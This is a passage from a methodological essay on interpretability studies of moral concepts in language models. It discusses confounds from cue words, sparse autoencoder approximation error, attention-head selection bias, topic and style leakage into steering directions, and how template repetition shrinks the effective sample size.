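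Liga and colleagues then tried other cue words. The table's middle column gives the features' activation on moral pairs relative to their activation with "is morally" (the median across the ten dictionaries at layer 7 or deeper). For the last column, they ran a new search for features that separate moral from normative pairs. Any two groups of pairs will differ in some features, so they also counted the features that separate two kinds of norm from the other two, such as prudence and etiquette from aesthetics and evidence. The column gives the number of dictionaries in which more features separated moral from normative pairs than separated the norms in any of these splits.

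| Wording | Activation of the selected features | Dictionaries in which moral pairs stand apart |
|---|---|---|
| "... is morally" | 1.00 | 12 of 14 |
| "... is ethically" | 0.79 | 7 of 14 |
| "... is socially" | 0.50 | 2 of 14 |
| "... is logically" | 0.31 | 0 of 14 |
| "Morally speaking, ... is" | 0.18 | 9 of 14 |
| "... is" | 0.16 | 3 of 14 |

The originally selected features depend on the word at the end of the prompt. They are barely more active when the moral cue is moved to the front than when it is left out. But the separation in the last column appears wherever the cue is placed, so the cue may bring out something specific to moral content.

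A less interesting explanation is that "morally" suits the moral pairs best. With that word, the models' median preference for the better version was 1.00 for moral pairs, 0.69 for normative ones and 0.37 for descriptive ones. Without a cue word, the three were nearly equal (0.71, 0.68 and 0.64). "Socially" suits the etiquette pairs, and with that word they were distinct from the other kinds in 5 of the 14 dictionaries, compared with none for "morally", "logically" or no cue. The counts are small and the comparison wasn't planned, but they suggest that a well-fitting cue can make other kinds of pair look distinctive too.

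The remedy takes only a few extra runs. A researcher can give every pair, including the controls, the same ending, and then repeat the analysis once without the cue word and once with a cue that suits a different standard.

Reasoning features can have the same problem as moral ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines features that researchers had selected for being more active on text that contains reasoning, and concludes that many of them track words and phrases that recur in such text. Steering with one of these features makes the model produce the cue more often, which can easily be mistaken for causal evidence that the feature represents reasoning. According to the paper, these features track cues because an autoencoder can store a recurring cue in just one feature, whereas the rest of the behavior is spread over many dimensions and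 gets suppressed.

### What the dictionaries leave out

If that explanation is right, the dictionaries should miss much of the difference between two versions of a pair. Liga and colleagues measured how much they miss. For each pair, they compared the real difference between the two activations, *d*, with the difference *d̂* between the dictionary's two approximations:

*R*² = 1 − |*d* − *d̂*|² / |*d*|²

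A value of 1 means that the dictionary reproduces the whole difference between the two activations, and 0 means that it does no better than assuming they are identical. On the original pairs, the median value across the 14 dictionaries was 0.04. On the annotated pairs, 13 of the 14 values were below zero with the cue word "morally", and the values ranged from 0.10 to 0.49 without it.

The dictionaries approximate each single activation fairly well, but their error can be larger than the difference between the paired activations. In the dictionaries that Liga and colleagues examined closely, the difference was 4 to 11 per cent of the activation's squared length, and the error was 16 to 29 per cent. A search that finds no moral feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has no moral representation.

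The approximation error also spoiled an early attempt to remove features. Liga and colleagues set the chosen features to zero, then replaced the activation with the dictionary's approximation. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, removing 97 selected features this way lowered the measure of moral judgment by 0.099. Removing 97 random features lowered it by 0.092, so nearly all of the effect came from the approximation. In later experiments, they subtracted only the chosen features' contribution and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

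The marker that opens every prompt dominated any average over the whole text, because its activation has a length of 425 to 499, against 5 to 9 for other tokens. One dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B seemed to explain 99.9 per cent of the variance with the marker included, but only 83 per cent without it.

### Controls that differ in more than content

Tests of attention heads gave a similar false result. Liga and colleagues first used the 73 moral pairs and 32 control pairs on topics such as Paris weather in summer and winter. The controls had endings like "is typically" and their own answer words, such as "warm" and "pleasant" versus "cold" and "chilly". In Llama-3.2-1B, copying a head's output from one version of a pair into the other had, on average, 2.25 times the effect on moral pairs that it had on controls. The effect was significantly larger on moral pairs for 442 of the model's 512 heads.

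It isn't plausible that 86 per cent of a model's heads are specifically moral, so Liga and colleagues compared the moral pairs with 81 normative pairs that had the same ending and the same answer words. The ratio fell to 1.03, which shows that moral content wasn't responsible for the excess. But the normative pairs differ from the old controls in their ending, their answer words and their content, since they describe what people do rather than the weather. This experiment can't separate the effects of those three changes.

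The model's stronger preferences on moral pairs don't explain the excess either. Its average preference was 0.39 on the moral pairs and 0.25 on both the normative pairs and the controls. But the effects of all heads added up to 3.5 on the moral pairs, 3.4 on the normative pairs and 1.6 on the controls.

This is why Liga and colleagues later expressed each head's effect as a share of the total for the pair. For the head that had looked most specific in Llama-3.2-1B, the ratio of its effect on moral pairs to its effect on control pairs fell from 4.64 to 2.41. The correction also removed an apparent effect of instruction tuning. Tuning had seemed to reduce the number of moral heads by 32 to 95 per cent in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, but not in larger models. It had mostly changed the overall size of the effects on moral pairs. When Liga and colleagues counted heads by their shares,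 the number rose after tuning in five of the seven model pairs.

### Heads tested on the pairs that selected them

A head's measured effect is partly chance. If a researcher picks the ten highest-scoring heads out of 512, the selection favors heads that happened to do well on those particular pairs, so testing them on the same pairs overstates their effect. In an early analysis of features, Liga and colleagues measured specificity in two ways and got 17.85 and 19.56. After they accounted for the selection, the values were 1.92 and 1.49.

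Testing on new pairs corrects for heads that were selected by chance, but a subtler bias remains. Any two sets of pairs distribute their effects among the heads somewhat differently because they contain different verbs, topics and constructions. In Llama-3.2-1B, 210 heads had a significantly larger share of the effect on the moral pairs than on the 81 normative pairs, and only two heads were among the top ten for both sets. Heads chosen on moral pairs will therefore tend to have a slightly larger share on new moral pairs than on normative ones, even if morality doesn't cause the difference.

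To measure this bias, Liga and colleagues repeated the selection in reverse, which they call the mirror image. They chose ten heads on half of the moral pairs and calculated how much larger the heads' share was on the other moral pairs than on normative ones. Then they chose ten heads on half of the normative pairs and calculated how much larger *their* share was on the remaining normative pairs than on moral ones. If both selections favor their own kind equally, there is nothing special about the moral heads. The table gives averages over the 14 models and 200 random divisions:

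| Prompt | Chosen on moral pairs: moral share ÷ normative share | Chosen on normative pairs: normative share ÷ moral share |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, then "... is morally" | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Examples, then "... is" | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| "... is morally" alone | 1.18 | 0.93 |

The two selections are about equal in the first row. The normative heads are more specific to their own kind in the second row, and the moral heads are in the third. The 1.18 is the best case for moral heads in this comparison, but it disappears when the two example sentences come first in the prompt.

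Liga and colleagues also searched directly for the heads whose moral share most exceeded their normative share. On new pairs, the ratio of the two shares was between 1.1 and 1.7, depending on the model and prompt. This result is less impressive than it would be alone, because the reverse search gave ratios of 1.0 to 1.6, and searches that separated two kinds of norm from the other two gave 0.9 to 1.7.

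The wrong comparison can also make agreement between constructions look meaningful. The original moral pairs came in four constructions, and the heads with the largest effects overlapped across them far more than random sets of heads would (*p* < 0.00001). But the overlap was just as large when Liga and colleagues divided the same pairs into four groups at random. Some heads have large effects on almost any pair, so overlap greater than that of random sets does not by itself show that the same moral heads are at work in every construction.

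### People, topics and style

Moral pairs may have a different subject from descriptive pairs, even when the ending is the same and the test pairs are new. All 40 descriptive pairs in the main set are phrases about things in a single sentence pattern, and the located heads had a smaller share on them. The raffle pairs showed that, without the cue word, this difference was entirely between people and things. Otherwise, the smaller share could have been mistaken for evidence that the heads respond to conduct.

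The same confound can affect probes. Reblitz-Richardson's probes lost accuracy in the early layers after animacy and register cues were removed. A researcher can check for such cues by marking whether each sentence mentions a person and how formal it is. If a classifier given only those marks can predict the moral label, the set needs rebalancing.

Topic is harder to control because there are so many topics. Liga and colleagues tried to measure its influence by counting the neurons that respond differently to two groups of pairs. Two random halves of the moral pairs usually differed in at most two neurons, but moral pairs about care differed from other moral pairs in 13 to 1,900 neurons, depending on the model and prompt. Comparisons between kinds of norm, which differ in both standard and topic, didn't consistently give higher counts. So we can't use such counts to distinguish a difference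 in standard from a difference in topic.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, training on the deliberately unbalanced set of topics described earlier nearly halved the steering score. The paper's basic method finds a concept's direction by taking the average activation for that concept and subtracting the mean of the averages for all the concepts, so a topic that is unusually common in one concept's examples becomes part of that concept's direction.

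A researcher who has labeled the topics can balance them. The paper's filter needs no topic labels. It finds directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than the other concepts' examples, and keeps only the part of the steering direction that lies along them. This works when the other concepts' examples also vary in topic. But if children appear only in the moral sentences, the comparison sentences don't vary in whether they mention a child, so nothing makes the filter remove "child" from the moral direction. To fix this, the researcher has to write comparison sentences about children.

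A direction can also capture style. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) subtracted average activations to derive directions for 67 behaviors of chat models, such as taking initiative or being concise. They steered three models along the directions that worked and measured how every other behavior changed. A single pattern, from terse to elaborate, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in these side effects, whereas the main pattern in text from the unsteered models accounted for no more than 10 per cent. The result shows that directions for very different behaviors can have much the same effect on style. The 64 per cent figure can't be carried over to moral directions, because the behaviors aren't moral concepts and the prompts weren't minimal pairs.

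Ong and colleagues also found that the similarity between two directions poorly predicts their side effects. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23 per cent of the variation. A low cosine between a moral direction and a formality direction is therefore weak evidence that steering will leave style unchanged. It is safer to steer along the moral direction and measure the length and formality of the model's output.

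### Many sentences from few templates

Templates make it easy to produce hundreds of sentences from a few parts. But as the worked example with one word pair in 40 templates showed, repetition doesn't remove the effect of the particular words used. Repetition also makes a result look more certain than it is, because sentences from the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction. If *n* items come in groups of average size *m*, and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group, the effective number of independent items is

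*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

*The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether language models share human illusions about time, uses 6,684 paired scenarios from 115 templates, or about 58 per template. Under hypothetical correlations of 0.1 and 0.5 between results from the same template, the scenarios would be worth about 1,000 and 226 independent ones, respectively. The study therefore groups scenarios by template when computing its uncertainty.

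A set of moral pairs usually repeats both its templates and its word pairs. With *W* word pairs, each placed in all of *T* templates, the variance of the average result is

σ²(words)/*W* + σ²(templates)/*T* + σ²(rest)/(*W* × *T*)

where the three σ² are the variation due to the choice of words, to the choice of template and to everything else. Adding templates does nothing to the first term. Suppose the words account for half of the total variation, the templates for 30 per cent and the rest for 20 per cent:

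| Illustrative set | Sentence pairs | Worth this many independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 word pairs in each of 4 templates | 40 | 8 |
| 10 word pairs in each of 40 templates | 400 | 17 |
| 40 word pairs, each in its own template | 40 | 40 |

The set of 400 is worth less than half as much as the 40 pairs in the last row. A researcher who can write more material should use new verbs in new sentences before putting old verbs into more templates.

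Repetition also affects the split into training and test sets. With 10 word pairs in 4 templates, a random split will almost certainly put "betrayed" and "greeted" in both sets. To prevent this, the researcher can reserve two word pairs and one template. The 24 sentence pairs that use neither are for training, and the 2 that use both are for testing. The other 14 share either words or a template with the test pairs, so they must be left out of that round. Repeating this for every combination of one template and one of five groups of two word pairs takes 20 rounds and tests each of the 40 sentence pairs once.

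To compute confidence intervals, the researcher resamples word pairs and templates separately, each with replacement, rather than resampling sentences. The two draws are then combined into a new set. If a word pair comes up twice and a template three times, their combination counts six times. For each new set, the researcher has to repeat every choice that depended on the data, such as the best layer or the top ten heads.

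*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, has the same double repetition, with up to 116 survey questions answered for each of up to 2,700 invented biographies. When the researchers allowed for both kinds of repetition, the large effects of ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age did not. Paraphrases and repeated answers add more repetition. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, all its paraphrases and every answer to them as one unit, which reduces 195 prompts to 75 in one of its tests. For one measurement, counting every row separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

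No correction can make up for having very few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this kind of adjustment. With 11 to 20 groups, a test's nominal 5 per cent false positive rate rises to between 8 and 12 per cent. Many template sets have fewer groups than that. Liga and colleagues resample whole pairs, which is reasonable because no two pairs share half of their content words. But their moral and normative pairs use only four sentence patterns, so their intervals can't reflect how the results might change with other patterns.

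### Rewording templates in studies of bias

Researchers who measure social bias met these problems earlier. They put the names of social groups into fixed sentences and compare a model's responses. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded earlier studies' templates by hand without changing their meaning and repeated the measurements on four tasks. Changes in measured bias ranged from an 81 per cent decrease, when the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, to a 162 per cent increase, when it filled in a missing word.

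Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models about each statement using five equivalent questions. The model's choice changed at least once in 17.1 per cent of the combinations of model and statement. A single model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points between wordings. However, the ranking of the models mostly stayed the same, with changes concentrated in the middle. Comparisons between models may therefore hold even when rewording makes individual answers unreliable.

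A new wording can also change which items produce a usable answer. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of their residents. The ratings were nearly neutral, and the paper tested whether this depended on the exact wording but found no sign that it did. However, reversing the rating scale raised the refusal rate on the intelligence question from 10 to 61 per cent.

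A similar effect occurs with moral pairs, because Liga and colleagues use a pair only if the model prefers one of its two versions. For Qwen2.5-3B, all 40 descriptive pairs were usable when the prompt consisted of the two example sentences, the phrase and "is", but only 3 were usable when it consisted of just the phrase and "is morally". Comparing those prompts would have meant comparing different sets of pairs, so Liga and colleagues left the second case out of their averages.

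All these studies looked at outputs. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examines activations, using pairs that differ in a demographic word. The researchers had a language model paraphrase template pairs and kept the 208 pairs in which both versions still contained their demographic word. Probes separated the two classes almost perfectly both before and after paraphrasing. But the distance between the classes, measured in units of the spread within them, fell to roughly half. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B it fell further, from 8.3 to 2.8.

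The probe's score hardly shows this drop because it is already at its ceiling. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the chance that a random member of one class outscores a random member of the other is

Φ(*s*/√2)

where *s* is the distance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a distance of 8.3, this is practically 1. For 2.8 it is still about 0.98, and the measured value was 0.984.

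Halving the distance would lower accuracy more for a probe that starts with a smaller distance. Under the same assumption, an accuracy of 96 per cent, like that of Reblitz-Richardson's moral-neutral probes, corresponds to a distance of about 3.5, and halving it would reduce the accuracy to about 81 per cent. We don't know whether moral pairs would lose as much as demographic ones, because Reblitz-Richardson described paraphrasing the test sentences as a check but did not run it.

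### The case for templates

Several of the errors in this section were found only because the wording was fixed, so they don't show that researchers should give up templates for natural text. Liga and colleagues could exchange "morally" and "typically" because each stood in a known place in otherwise unchanged prompts. Natural text has the same confound, since moral passages also contain more words like "wrong" and "ethical". But it is much harder to test there, because those words occur in different places and forms, and removing them changes the rest of the passage.

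Strict templates also keep the tokens aligned, which activation patching requires. In 26 or 27 of the 73 original moral pairs, depending on the tokenizer, the two versions had different lengths. Liga and colleagues had lined them up from the left, so the positions after the edit didn't match. When they traced how each pair's effect travels through the layers, the starting layer mattered for some pairs ("layered") but not for others ("flat"). The profile was layered exactly when the worse version had more tokens, in all 665 combinations of model and pair, and the distinction vanished with versions of equal length. It had looked like a stable property of the models because instruction tuning didn't change it.

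Natural text usually has no matching version to compare it with, so it allows fewer experiments. When Liga and colleagues used the ETHICS scenarios, they could remove attention heads but couldn't patch them, because there was no matching run to copy activations from.

A result from templates may not go far beyond them. Liga and colleagues took a direction for moral approval from the 73 original pairs and used it to score ETHICS scenarios. A random acceptable scenario outscored a random unacceptable one 67 per cent of the time in Llama-3.2-1B and 71 per cent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, where chance would be 50. The direction carries over to these scenarios to some extent, but much less than results within a set of templates might suggest. Templates are better for finding out what a component responds to, but natural text is better for finding out how much it matters in ordinary use, so I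 would not take the size of an effect in a template study as an estimate for natural text.

Paraphrasing is a possible compromise, but it has its own problems. In the study of demographic pairs, most of the paraphrases failed the check for whether they had kept the demographic word. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tests social bias with 54 versions of every prompt, but varies only the instructions around each question. It leaves the questions themselves unchanged, partly because a language model that paraphrased them might add its own biases.

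Editing natural sentences one word at a time seems more promising. For example, replacing "smothered" with "soothed" in the ETHICS scenario about a crying baby gives a minimal pair without a template. If the replacement has the same number of tokens, patching works as it does with templates. A few hundred such pairs from different sources would have no common sentence pattern for a component to respond to. The pairs would still need human ratings. Because the swap also changes how pleasant the sentence is, they would also need non-moral pairs, edited in the same way, for comparison.
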